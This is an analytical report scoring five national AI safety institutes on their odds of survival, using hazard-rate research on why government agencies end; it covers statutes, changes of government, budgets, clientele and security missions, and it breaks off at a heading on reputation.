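# How likely national AI safety institutes are to survive: five institutes scored against research on agency survival

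## The five institutes and what it means for an agency to end

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies the risks of advanced AI, usually by testing models built by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Britain opened the first one in 2023, and several other governments followed within about a year. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tracked which government agencies disappear and tried to work out why, and their findings offer some evidence about whether these institutes will last. This report applies those findings to the British, American, Korean and Japanese institutes and to the EU AI Office, which does similar technical work but is also a regulator.

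### The five bodies

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models and studies their risks so that ministers and officials can act on the results. It grew out of an earlier team called the Frontier AI Taskforce and dates its launch to the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems. The Commerce Department announced it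 in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and it was later called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. The Commission, the EU's executive, created it in January 2024. It supervises the companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, whereas the other four bodies mainly test, research and advise.

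The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. It evaluates AI systems, researches their risks and represents Korea in joint work with other countries' institutes.

Japan launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. The institute writes guides to evaluating AI systems and red-teaming them (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses), and it coordinates AI safety work across several ministries.

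### Two rules for deciding that an agency has ended

Suppose the Japanese government folded its institute into a larger cybersecurity agency, and the same staff kept running the same tests under a new director. Some people would call that a reorganisation and others a closure. Anyone who counts agency deaths has to decide in advance whether to include such cases, and the two studies most relevant here made different choices.

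*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) tracks US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. It counts an agency as terminated if the government eliminates it and all its functions, or if its name, location and function all change. In the second case, some staff and work carry on, but the organisation has lost its identity. An agency that is only renamed, or that moves intact into a larger agency, counts as surviving.

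Lewis also needed a rule for when an agency begins, because an agency that ends often has a successor whose lifespan must be measured separately. He counted an agency as new if it had a new name and different functions from any earlier agency. The National Archives and Records Service of 1949 counted as new, although it kept much of the character of the body it replaced. The Social Security Administration did not count as new when it became independent in 1994, because it kept its name despite taking on some new responsibilities.

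Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, used a broader definition. They studied 723 British "arm's length" agencies, which do public work at some distance from ministers, from 1985 to 2008. They treat an agency as ended when outsiders have reason to reconsider what they believed about it, so they count mergers, absorptions, splits, reorganisations and exits from the public sector as well as abolition.

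Their reason is reputation, meaning what an agency's several audiences believe about its competence, intentions and record. An agency builds this reputation over years, under a particular name. A successor may have the same legal task, but broadcasters, growers or investors will wait to see how it behaves before they trust it. If reputation is what a government destroys when it closes an agency, a merger can destroy it too.

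The two rules can give different results for the British Independent Television Commission, which sold licences to commercial broadcasters and checked that they kept to the terms. In 2003 Parliament replaced it with the Office of Communications (Ofcom), which also took over the regulatory work of four other agencies. Greasley and Hanretty count this as a termination. They acknowledge the objection that the formal policy may have stayed the same, but reply that the merged regulators had different traditions and priorities, so television companies could no longer rely on their old assumptions. Under Lewis's rule the case is arguable. The name disappeared and the work moved to a new organisation, but licensing continued, and one could say the Commission passed intact into a larger body. The answer depends on whether a much wider remit counts as a change of function.

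The Apple and Pear Research Council was much smaller. It was set up in 1989 and used a levy on fruit growers to fund research useful to them. The industry shrank, and a 2002 review criticised the council's performance and recommended a merger with the Horticultural Development Council. In 2003 the government carried out the merger by dissolving the fruit council and extending the larger council's remit to cover apples and pears, so Greasley and Hanretty record one death and one survivor. A strict reader of Lewis could again say that the function had only moved to another body.

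The two studies' termination rates are not directly comparable, because applying the wider rule to the same history will yield more endings.

An AI institute is most usefully counted as ended when it no longer exists as a distinct organisation, whether the government abolished it, merged it or replaced it. A new name alone is not enough. Greasley and Hanretty mention renaming alongside abolition because a new name can signal a break, but none of the six kinds of ending they adopt from earlier research is a plain change of name. The meaning of a new name also varies. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, a minister told Parliament that the team's priorities had not changed, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). The American centre's latest name is probably weak evidence about the centre itself, since a presidential order of September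 2026 required every federal agency to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

Another difficulty is what counts as an agency. Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the government's printed manual. Greasley and Hanretty left out bodies that lack formal distance from ministers. The American centre is a small unit within NIST and the British institute is part of a ministry, so both would probably have fallen outside these samples. A department can dissolve an internal team by reassigning its staff, and official lists of public bodies may not record this.

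### An institute can last and still lose its work

Other things can go wrong for an organisation besides its end, and they often matter more to the public. Three outcomes need separate treatment.

In one sense, an agency ends when the organisation ceases to exist. The US Bureau of Mines is a clear case. In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress eliminated the bureau, along with its personnel and most of its functions.

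In another, the organisation lasts but the government cuts its work or ignores it. According to press reports at the time, Britain's Food Standards Agency came close to abolition after the 2010 election. It survived, and so counts as alive in a dataset of terminations, but ministers took food labelling and checks on authenticity (whether food is what the label claims) back into their own departments. When processors later passed off horse meat as beef, the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, linked the scandal to those reforms.

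The American AI centre may be moving in this direction. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that the centre lacks a permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. However, NIST lists a document on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing that the centre issued under its newest name, so it has not stopped publishing entirely. The complaint from Congress concerned only the centre's public reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

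In the remaining outcome, the work passes to another body. This often accompanies the end of an organisation, and Lewis regards it as the usual pattern. For example, Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated transport, and created a Surface Transportation Board to do what was left of its job. But an agency can also lose work while it still exists. Reuters, relaying the news site The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that in October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three of the American centre's senior officials to the White House. An unnamed official described the plan. If it goes ahead, the centre could keep its name and its place in NIST while the decisions about testing move elsewhere.

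Survival studies measure the end of the organisation. Someone who mainly wants governments to keep testing AI models might accept an institute's end if a capable successor took over, and would have good reason to worry about an institute that survived with nothing to do.

### Measuring the risk: ten invented agencies

Researchers prefer to measure survival by the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The simplest measure, the share of agencies that have ended by some date, is a poor one because it treats an agency that lasted forty years like one that lasted two, and it ignores how long the agencies were observed.

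In an invented example, ten agencies start on the same day and we follow them for five years. One ends in the first year, two in the second, none in the third, one in the fourth and one in the fifth. The hazard rate for a year is the number of agencies that end during that year divided by the number that still existed when it began.

| Year | Alive at the start | End during the year | Hazard rate |
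|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 = 10% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 2/9 = 22% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0/7 = 0% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 1/7 = 14% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 = 17% |

The second column adds up to 10 + 9 + 7 + 7 + 6 = 39 agency-years of exposure. With five endings, the average hazard rate is 5/39, or about 13% a year.

Five agencies still exist when the data end. Statisticians call them right-censored, because the record shows only that each lasted at least five years. Leaving them out gives an average life of (1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 5)/5 = 2.8 years, which makes agencies look very fragile. Treating them as if they had all closed on the last day gives (14 + 25)/10 = 3.9 years, which is still too low. The hazard rate avoids both mistakes because it counts the survivors' 25 agency-years as exposure but counts no endings for them. If the average hazard of 5/39 stayed constant, the expected life would be 39/5 = 7.8 years.

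Censoring on this scale is normal. Of the 723 agencies in Greasley and Hanretty's data, 420 ended within the period, which leaves roughly 42% with an unknown final age. Lewis gives 38% for his own sample, though his counts of 426 agencies and 251 terminations imply 41%. He also points out that the method has to assume every surviving agency will end eventually, when some may never do so. To see how much this mattered, he reran his models as if the survivors had lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of fixed traits, such as how an agency was created, shrank but stayed statistically significant.

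A hazard ratio is one group's hazard rate divided by another's. Suppose that Parliament created five of the ten invented agencies by statute and that ministers created the other five by decision. Among the ministerial agencies, one ends in year 1, one in year 2 and one in year 4, and two survive all five years. Their exposure is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 17 agency-years, so their hazard rate is 3/17, or 17.6%. Among the statutory agencies, one ends in year 2 and one in year 5, and three survive. Their exposure is 2 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22 agency-years, so their hazard rate is 2/22, or 9.1%. The hazard ratio for statutory agencies is 9.1/17.6, or about 0.52, so in any given year they are about half as likely to end as ministerial agencies. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups faced the same risk, and a ratio above 1 would mean that statutory agencies faced more.

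Ten agencies are far too few to support such a conclusion. Had the statutory agency that closed in year 5 held on for a few more months, the ratio would have dropped to about 0.26. The two groups might also differ in some other way, perhaps in size or age. Both published studies therefore use larger samples and a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others in the model constant:

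h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, each x is a trait of the agency or its surroundings (1 for a statutory agency, say, and 0 otherwise), and each b is the estimated weight of that trait. The hazard ratio for a trait is e^b, so a ratio of 0.52 corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.66. In the basic model, a trait multiplies the risk by the same amount at every age. Lewis tested this assumption and found no reason to reject it. Greasley and Hanretty found that it failed for government debt and for one type of agency, the public corporation, so they let those effects change with the agency's age.

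The chance that a particular agency will close depends on the baseline hazard as well as the hazard ratio, and nobody knows the baseline for AI institutes. For example, a hazard ratio of 2 raises a baseline of 1% a year to 2%, which gives about a 10% chance of ending within five years, but it raises a baseline of 20% to 40%, which gives a 92% chance.

The five institutes' own record is too short to supply a closure rate. By November 2026 they had existed for a combined total of about 13 agency-years, and none had closed. This is weak evidence of safety, because even with a 10% chance of closure per institute each year, there would be a 0.9¹³, or about 25%, chance of seeing no closures so far. The count of zero also depends on how an ending is defined. NIST says the American institute was "re-established" under a new name in June 2025. Someone who took that word literally and applied the wider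 rule could record one ending in 13 agency-years, a hazard rate of nearly 8% a year.

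## What survival studies found about law, money and changes of government

American political scientists long believed that government agencies hardly ever end. Much of the evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which examined the agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973. Lewis reports that only 27 of Kaufman's 421 agencies had ended by 1976. Of the agencies already operating in 1923, around 15% had ended, according to Lewis's *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004). Spread evenly over fifty years, that is a hazard rate of about 0.3% a year.

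Kaufman's method missed many closures. It left out any agency that opened and closed between his two years, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. It also missed agencies that closed before 1923. Short-lived agencies are the most likely to fall between his two years, so his sample favoured durable ones. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside cabinet departments. Lewis cites work by Kenneth Meier suggesting that regulators inside departments have a more favourable environment than independent commissions. If that holds more widely, being inside a larger body may itself give an agency some protection.

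### Lewis's 426 federal agencies

Lewis avoided these gaps by following agencies from their creation. He took his list from the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of closed agencies. Of his 426 agencies, 251 (59%) ended, although the article gives 62%. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so the average hazard rate was 251/6,550, or 3.8% a year, more than ten times the rate for Kaufman's 1923 group.

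Lewis's explanation is that people who fail to stop an agency's creation often keep opposing it, and a change of government gives them another chance. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had published cotton price forecasts that some members of Congress disliked. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation opposed the agency, and Southern conservatives resented the racial overtones of a survey it had carried out in Mississippi. After Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary closed the agency and gave its work to two other services.

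Lewis used the Cox model to separate politics from other causes. For every agency and every year, he recorded whether the agency ended, the agency's characteristics and who held power. For each closure, the model compares the agency that ended with all the others that had reached the same age. If agencies not created by statute end more often than their numbers would predict, statutory creation gets a negative coefficient. Because the model only compares agencies of the same age, Lewis did not need to estimate the baseline hazard.

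The coefficient for statutory creation is −0.73, which gives a hazard ratio of e^−0.73, or 0.48, so the hazard is 52% lower. The table gives hazard ratios for the main factors in Lewis's first model, calculated in the same way. Each range extends 1.96 of his standard errors either side of the coefficient, converted to hazard ratios. Where a range includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

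| Factor | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | −0.73 | 0.48 | 0.37–0.63 |
| The president's party differs from the one at creation | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.21–2.35 |
| The House majority differs from the one at creation | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.93–1.81 |
| One party holds both Congress and the presidency | 0.67 | 1.95 | 1.43–2.67 |
| The president is a Republican | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.11–1.92 |
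| The country is at war | 0.96 | 2.61 | 1.91–3.57 |
| The agency is temporary by design | 1.30 | 3.67 | 1.92–7.01 |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | −0.14 | 0.87 | 0.67–1.12 |

**Law.** Lewis gives two reasons why a statute should help an agency survive. Congress must pass another law to undo it, whereas one executive decision can undo another. An agency with a statute also deals with the congressional committees that authorise its work as well as those that fund it, which gives it more chances to win allies. Kaufman had found no difference between agencies with and without a statute, but Lewis's result holds in two further checks. His estimate stays at about 0.48 when he replaces party labels with scores for how liberal or conservative politicians are, and falls to 0.39 in a smaller sample with detailed budget figures.

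About half of the agency-years in these data belong to statutory agencies. If the average hazard is 3.8% a year and the ratio is 0.48, about 5.2% of agencies without a statute would end each year, and about 23% would end within five years. For agencies with a statute, the figures are 2.5% and 12%. This rough calculation assumes a constant hazard and no other differences between the groups, so it shows only the approximate size of the effect.

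This result may not apply fully to a young institute that might get a statute later, for two reasons. Congress may be more willing to legislate for agencies that already have broad support, so some of the apparent protection may come from that support rather than from the statute. The variable also records how an agency began, not whether a legislature later passed a statute for it, which is called codification. Codification should make closure legally harder in the same way, but Lewis's coefficient does not estimate its effect.

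**Changes of government.** The single-factor ratios understate the effect of one party replacing another across Congress and the presidency. In a second model, Lewis added a term for agencies that face three conditions at once: a different House majority, a president of a different party, and unified government (one party holding both Congress and the presidency). The coefficients are −0.14 for the changed House, 0.41 for the changed president, 0.56 for unified government and 0.75 for the added term.

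For an agency created under unified government, only the 0.56 coefficient applies while its founders remain in power. If the other party then takes full control, all four coefficients apply and add up to 1.58. The difference of 1.02 nearly triples the hazard, since e^1.02 is about 2.8. Lewis also reports that the complete change raises the hazard by 236% compared with divided government and no change of party. His published coefficients instead give e^1.58, an increase of nearly 390%. His figure is close to the sum of the separate percentage changes, about 224%, so it is probably too low.

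His survival curves show a less dramatic difference. Agencies created under one party's unified government that later operate under the other party's unified government are about 20% less likely to survive ten years, and 25% less likely to survive thirty. Divided government helps an agency survive because its defenders are more likely to control at least one branch.

Agencies faced a higher hazard of termination in wartime, so a national emergency does not necessarily protect them. Lewis counted the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War, and he attributes the higher hazard to presidents rearranging the government to fight. His variable records whether the country was at war, so it does not test whether agencies that do security work last longer.

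**Money.** Lewis found little evidence for political scientists' expectation that large agencies are harder to close. His main measure of size is crude, recording only whether an agency has its own line in the federal budget. When he removed the temporary agencies, the hazard ratio for a budget line fell from 0.87 to 0.83, which is statistically significant only at his loosest threshold. He also tested the size of each agency's first budget. The coefficient is −0.03 for each unit of the budget's natural logarithm, so an agency with ten times the budget would have a hazard about 7% lower, a difference well within the margin of error. This second test covers only 247 agencies, because many others, especially in defence and foreign affairs, have no separate budget line.

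### Agencies designed to resist the president

Besides passing a statute, Congress can protect an agency by giving its leaders fixed terms, so that a president cannot simply replace them, or by requiring that its board include members of both parties. It can also let the agency send its budget request to Congress without the usual White House review. Lewis's 2004 article uses almost the same data to examine whether agencies with these protections last longer. The hazard ratios below come from a single Cox model that includes all of these features and each year's political conditions.

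| Feature | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | 0.54 |
| The agency was exempt from presidential reorganisation plans | 0.10 |
| The agency bypasses normal White House budget review | 0.30 |
| Its leaders serve fixed terms | 0.63 |
| Its appointees must come from more than one party | 0.46 |
| It is a regulator | 0.45 |
| A board or commission runs it | 1.99 |

The most striking number in the table, 0.10, is for agencies that Congress exempted from presidential reorganisation plans. Until the early 1980s, presidents could reorganise agencies by submitting a plan that took effect unless Congress objected. The number is the least useful in the table because presidents no longer have this power and only one exempt agency in the data ended, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Lewis warns that so few cases may exaggerate the effect.

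The estimates for the other protections also rest on small numbers of agencies. Thirty-nine agencies bypassed budget review, 59 had leaders with fixed terms and 23 had rules on party balance. The result for fixed terms is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Still, all the estimates are in the same direction, and some differences are large over long periods. Lewis estimates that an agency outside normal budget review has close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20% for other agencies. For regulators the figures are 48% and 25%.

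Lewis thinks protected agencies last longer partly because they are harder to close and partly because of the policies they adopt. In his view, an agency that the president cannot easily direct will tend to adopt policies acceptable to the middle of Congress, so Congress will have less reason to end it. Fixed terms and party balance are the best evidence for this, because they barely make an agency legally harder to close, yet agencies with them have a lower risk of closure. But Lewis had no measure of the agencies' policies and assumed that protected agencies stay closer to Congress.

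### Young agencies and tight budgets

In older theories, agencies become safer every year as they build ties with the people they serve. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a different pattern. They assume that a politician who creates an agency does not know whether it will be incompetent or pursue its own aims. The politician learns this mainly from rare, visible failures, such as the savings and loan crisis that preceded the closure of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989.

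Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so the politician waits until the expected losses from keeping it open clearly exceed the cost of closing it. The risk of closure is close to zero in the first months, when there is too little evidence to justify it. The risk rises as weak agencies accumulate failures, then falls once most of them have been closed and the remaining agencies have good records. Some agencies never fail often enough to be worth closing.

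Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 of the federal agencies, leaving out temporary ones, and found that the hazard rose and then fell. In a model that treats each year of age separately, the odds of closure in the fifth year are about twice those in the first. This difference is barely significant at the 10% level, so the initial rise is less certain than the later decline. The pattern holds when the model accounts for party change, an obvious rival explanation because an agency's founders rarely lose power in its first year.

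The age at which risk peaks is less clear. The article's summary gives five years, its conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate, and the year-by-year model has statistically indistinguishable peaks at two and five. The smoother models also tend to overstate the risk to young agencies. All five AI institutes were two or three years old in November 2026, so they had passed the period of lowest risk. On this evidence, their risk is unlikely to fall for some years.

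The same article separates the kinds of executive action that Lewis had grouped together. Compared with agencies created by a president's executive order, the hazard ratio is 0.35 for agencies with a statute and 0.68 for agencies created by a department's own order. Carpenter and Lewis note that executive action can end both kinds of non-statutory agency, so the legal difficulty of ending them does not explain why departmental ones last longer. Perhaps an executive order ties an agency more visibly to one president and makes it a more attractive target for the next. The 95% range for departmental orders runs from 0.47 to 0.99, so the advantage could be very small.

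Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was larger. An extra $100 billion of deficit, in 1995 dollars, goes with a hazard of closure about one-third lower. This is their most surprising result, because politicians usually justify closures as savings.

They argue that closures cost money at first. The government has to pay severance and relocation costs, and often has to offer other spending to win over the agency's supporters. Most of the agency's legal duties then pass to another body, which needs funds to carry them out. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in 1996, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of its programmes would continue and that short-term costs would rise. She cited an official study of an earlier abolition plan that found savings of only $3.5 million.

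Another possible explanation is that a government with a surplus creates large new agencies that absorb smaller ones, as the federal drug enforcement agency absorbed four earlier bodies. Closures would then be common in surplus years for reasons unrelated to the cost of closing an agency. When Carpenter and Lewis added the number of new agencies to the Cox model, the effect of the surplus shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In their other two models, its significance remained borderline. The evidence is probably good enough to reject the idea that deficits make agencies more likely to close, but it does not establish that deficits protect them.

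A national deficit is different from a cut to one agency's own budget. Carpenter and Lewis note that severe cuts often come before formal closure and may be a first step towards it. An institute could therefore benefit from a government's reluctance to pay for closures and still be in danger if its own funding collapsed.

### British agencies at arm's length from ministers

American presidents and Congresses can block each other, which makes agencies harder to end, but a British government with a secure majority faces no such obstacle. Greasley and Hanretty therefore expected a change of government to be even more dangerous for agencies in Britain than in the United States. They studied 723 arm's length agencies over 5,713 agency-years and counted 420 endings, an average hazard of 7.4% a year. That is about twice Lewis's figure, but they also define an ending more broadly.

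They sorted the agencies into four kinds by the main reason for giving them some independence. Regulators let a government promise stable rules. A second kind shows that decisions are fair, as when an arts council awards grants without ministers' involvement. A third provides expert advice, and the fourth represents consumers or other groups. The ratios for purpose compare each of the other three kinds with the representative bodies.

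| Factor | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 0.50 | 0.34–0.75 |
| Fair decisions | 0.73 | 0.52–1.04 |
| Expert advice | 0.76 | 0.57–1.00 |
| Executive body or non-ministerial department, compared with an advisory body | 0.54 | 0.42–0.70 |
| Government further to the right, by one standard deviation | 1.19 | 1.06–1.32 |
| Greater policy distance from the founding government, by one standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.89–1.12 |

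For some hazard ratios, the article gives wider ranges than the table does, including 0.10 to 0.91 for regulation. Those ranges do not match the article's coefficients, so the table shows ranges recalculated from the limits of the coefficients. The conclusion about regulators is the same with either set of ranges.

Regulators faced about half the risk of closure that representative bodies did. Greasley and Hanretty argue that this is because investors and companies plan around a regulator, and a government that closes one makes its other promises less believable. Agencies for expert advice, the closest match to an institute that tests AI models and briefs ministers, had a smaller advantage over representative bodies, and it may be zero. The uncertainty ranges for agencies with different purposes overlap, so the study does not establish that regulators outlast expert bodies.

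The categories are also somewhat unreliable. The two researchers classified the agencies separately and agreed on 76% of them, then settled the rest by discussion. Many agencies have several purposes, and the rules counted any agency that did significant regulatory work as a regulator.

An organisation's form mattered about as much as its purpose. Executive bodies and non-ministerial departments faced about half the risk of abolition that advisory bodies did. Advisory bodies often have few staff and no separate budget, and Greasley and Hanretty suggest that more substantial organisations are harder to abolish. They had no reliable figures for staff or spending, so their finding is only indirect evidence that money helps an organisation survive.

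Public debt had a weak effect that varied with the agency's age and the government's politics. For an agency of average age, more debt raised the risk of termination slightly, especially under left-wing governments. For very young and older agencies, more debt went with a lower risk. Under a politically centrist government, the estimated increase in risk peaked when an agency was about five years old, at roughly 6% for a one-standard-deviation rise in debt (five percentage points of national income). Neither the American nor the British results support a simple rule that agencies are terminated when public finances are bad.

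Greasley and Hanretty used budget speeches to place each government on a left–right scale, then measured how far the current government stood from the one that had created each agency. To their surprise, greater distance made no difference to agencies' survival (the last result in the table). The range around the estimate is fairly narrow, so a large average effect is unlikely.

The study suggests three possible reasons but does not show which is right. British governments may not fill agencies with political allies as American theories assume, which would leave their successors less to undo. Each party may spare the other's agencies because it expects the same treatment later. Or agencies may adapt to a new government, giving it less reason to close them.

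It also provides limited evidence on party change, because Britain had only one in the period, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 1997. The Office of the National Lottery ended soon afterwards. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had criticised its director-general, who resigned in 1998 after the outcome of a libel case between two competitors for the lottery licence. The new government, which at the time favoured a non-profit operator, then replaced the office with a commission. Such cases show that a change of party can matter when combined with a scandal, even if it has no effect on the average agency.

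The model as a whole predicts how long individual agencies last only moderately well. Its concordance is 0.683, which means it correctly predicts which of two randomly chosen agencies will last longer about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A ranking of five institutes based on similar information is likely to put some pairs in the wrong order.

### New ministers can matter when new parties do not

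In *The politics of agency death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016) studied the British executive agencies that existed between 1989 and 2012 and found that politics strongly affected their survival. Executive agencies carry out government tasks, such as delivering services, and unlike arm's length agencies they are not meant to be independent of political control.

James and colleagues found that ministers tried to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers had created. Heavy media attention strengthened this effect. An agency's performance against its official targets did not affect its risk of closure, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed.

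This finding does not necessarily contradict Greasley and Hanretty's, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a Labour minister creates an agency in 2001 and another Labour minister takes over the department in 2003. Greasley and Hanretty's measure barely changes, because the government has hardly moved on the left–right scale. In the other study, the agency now faces a minister who did not create it. Both results could be true of the same agency if closures have more to do with ministers' personal ambitions than with party ideology.

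The agencies studied also differ in how independent they are from ministers. A minister who closes an independent regulator may damage the government's reputation for keeping its word. Closing a body already under political control doesn't carry that risk, so ministers have more freedom to rearrange it. An AI institute inside a ministry is under political control, like the bodies that James and colleagues studied, though its expert purpose is closer to that of many arm's length agencies.

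The finding about performance may still fit Carpenter and Lewis's theory that governments learn from failures, if governments respond mainly to visible ones. Missing an annual target rarely makes the news, but a financial collapse does, so an agency may survive years of mediocre results and then close after one public disaster. Carpenter and Lewis did not test whether closures follow visible failures, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

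Greasley and Hanretty's data stop in 2008, so they miss the changes made by the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition that replaced Labour in 2010. *Mass Administrative Reorganization, Media Attention, and the Paradox of Information*, a piece from the Midwest Political Science Association, reports that the coalition examined about 400 independent agencies and removed the independence of 32% of them, by absorbing them into departments or ending their work. At Greasley and Hanretty's average rate of 7.4% a year, it would take about five years for 32% of agencies to end.

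One review is not enough to prove that party change caused the closures, because the new government was also further to the right and heavily in debt. But it shows how quickly conditions can change. Greasley and Hanretty cautioned against applying their results to later coalition governments.

Evidence from other parliamentary countries is also consistent with an effect of party change. Greasley and Hanretty cite research on Lithuania that found more reorganisation with a complete change of governing coalition than with a partial one. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows all Swedish executive agencies from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise to remove protections their predecessors built in. If so, strong protection may also give a later government a reason to reorganise an agency.

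### The agencies that nobody counted

The AI institutes differ from the agencies in these samples in ways that could matter. Lewis excluded purely advisory bodies, as well as research bodies and small offices. Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies, health service bodies and the agencies of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. James and colleagues covered executive agencies, but not teams that are just part of a ministry, which lack that formal status.

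The resulting error could go either way. Small internal units are easier to dissolve than the agencies in the data, which suggests a higher baseline hazard. But a small unit may attract little attention from ministers or the press, and a research laboratory that hosts an institute may shield it from politics. Without records of comparable units that closed, researchers cannot tell which effect is larger.

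The missing agencies also limit what the hazard ratios can show. A statute may halve the risk for a typical federal agency but do less for a small office whose parent can move its staff elsewhere. A change of minister may matter more to a unit that reports directly to the minister than to one several layers down. The ratios are averages over hundreds of agencies, and no study estimated one for organisations of this kind.

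The hazard ratios here are also hard to apply to other countries because they all come from the United States and Britain. South Korea has a separately elected president, as the United States does, but its institute sits inside a type of research laboratory that Lewis left out. Japan has a parliamentary system like Britain's, so changes of minister may be a better guide there than changes of party, though the British studies cannot establish that. The European Commission fits neither model well, because member governments and the European Parliament share the power to change EU law. The findings about statutes and regulators probably transfer best to the EU AI Office, since their explanations depend less on a particular system of elections.

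## Turning five predictors into a score

The statistical evidence is strong for the founding instrument and weaker for budget. For clientele, security mission and reputation, the evidence comes mostly from case histories and studies that measured something related. O'Leary (2015), in *Agency termination in the UK*, analysed the British coalition's 2010 review of public bodies but had to leave out clientele and agency failure, because nobody had published measurements of either.

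### Clientele

Closing an agency usually saves each taxpayer very little but can greatly harm its regular users, so the users have more reason to organise. Lewis adds that the coalition that backed an agency's creation keeps defending it and seeking bigger budgets for it. He also expects an agency that affects many people to be harder to close than a small one that serves a single interest. His data include no measure of clientele, so he could not test either claim.

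*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) describes how a clientele supported and defended a government agency. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Bureau of Chemistry in the US Department of Agriculture, spent twenty years campaigning for a national law on the purity of food and medicines. More than a hundred organisations eventually backed his bill, including women's clubs and groups of doctors, farmers and temperance campaigners. Congress passed it in 1906, and the same organisations then fought off attempts to narrow the department's work.

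A single success could be unusual, and the best statistical test suggests that a link to an organised group isn't enough to protect an agency. Greasley and Hanretty compared regulators with bodies that represent consumers or other groups, and the representative bodies had the highest risk of termination.

The likely reason is that people lose little when a body that represents them closes. A consumer council watches a market and warns politicians about problems, but it usually has no power of its own. Companies that need a regulator's licence, however, can't carry on as before if nobody issues one. If this is right, clients protect an agency mainly because they depend on it, and much less because it speaks for them. Greasley and Hanretty instead explain the result by the government's credibility, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Consumers are also scattered and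 hard to organise, so the result may not apply to a well-organised industry.

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) provides another indirect test. It follows the 63 federal bodies that the United States created between 1933 and 1936, during the New Deal. Bodies that redistributed resources between social groups had a hazard rate 0.27 times that of bodies concerned with the general machinery of government (95% range 0.09 to 0.87, calculated from the published standard error). This fits the argument about dependence, because people who receive payments depend on the agency that makes them. In another of the study's models, however, the advantage shrank with age and disappeared after about 21 years. New Deal regulators had no clear advantage, so the British finding about regulators may not hold everywhere.

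### Security mission

Security work probably helps protect an AI institute, but nobody has measured the effect directly. Defence, intelligence and cyber agencies that rely on an institute's tests become clients inside the government, and they can object before a closure plan reaches the public. Political parties probably disagree less about preventing attacks than about regulating companies. Secret work also attracts less press coverage, which may help. James and colleagues found that heavy media attention made ministers more likely to close agencies that their predecessors had created.

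Lewis found a hazard ratio of 2.6 for wartime, which is grounds for caution about these reasons, although the extra risk could have fallen mainly on security agencies or mainly on other agencies. The New Deal study does not settle the matter. Its hazard ratio for war is about 1.3, but the range of 0.4 to 4.6 is compatible with both Lewis's result and no effect.

A security mission may protect an institute's testing better than it protects the institute. War could threaten a security body because the government values its work. If a serious AI-enabled cyberattack persuaded a government to put all its technical experts under one command, the AI institute's staff might get more money and influence while the institute was absorbed into a larger agency.

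Security needs also change. Boin and colleagues mention the Selective Service System, which ran the American military draft and was powerful until the Pentagon decided to rely on volunteers. The government set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply a fleet of airships, and Congress did not eliminate it until 1995, long after the airships had gone. An agency can evidently survive for decades with an outdated mission, but that mission gives opponents an easy argument for closing it.

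Security mission has the least evidence behind it of the five predictors. It belongs in the score because there are plausible reasons to think it predicts survival, and because governments have given some AI institutes explicit security tasks. Anyone who doubts its value can leave it out and compare totals out of 12.

### Reputation

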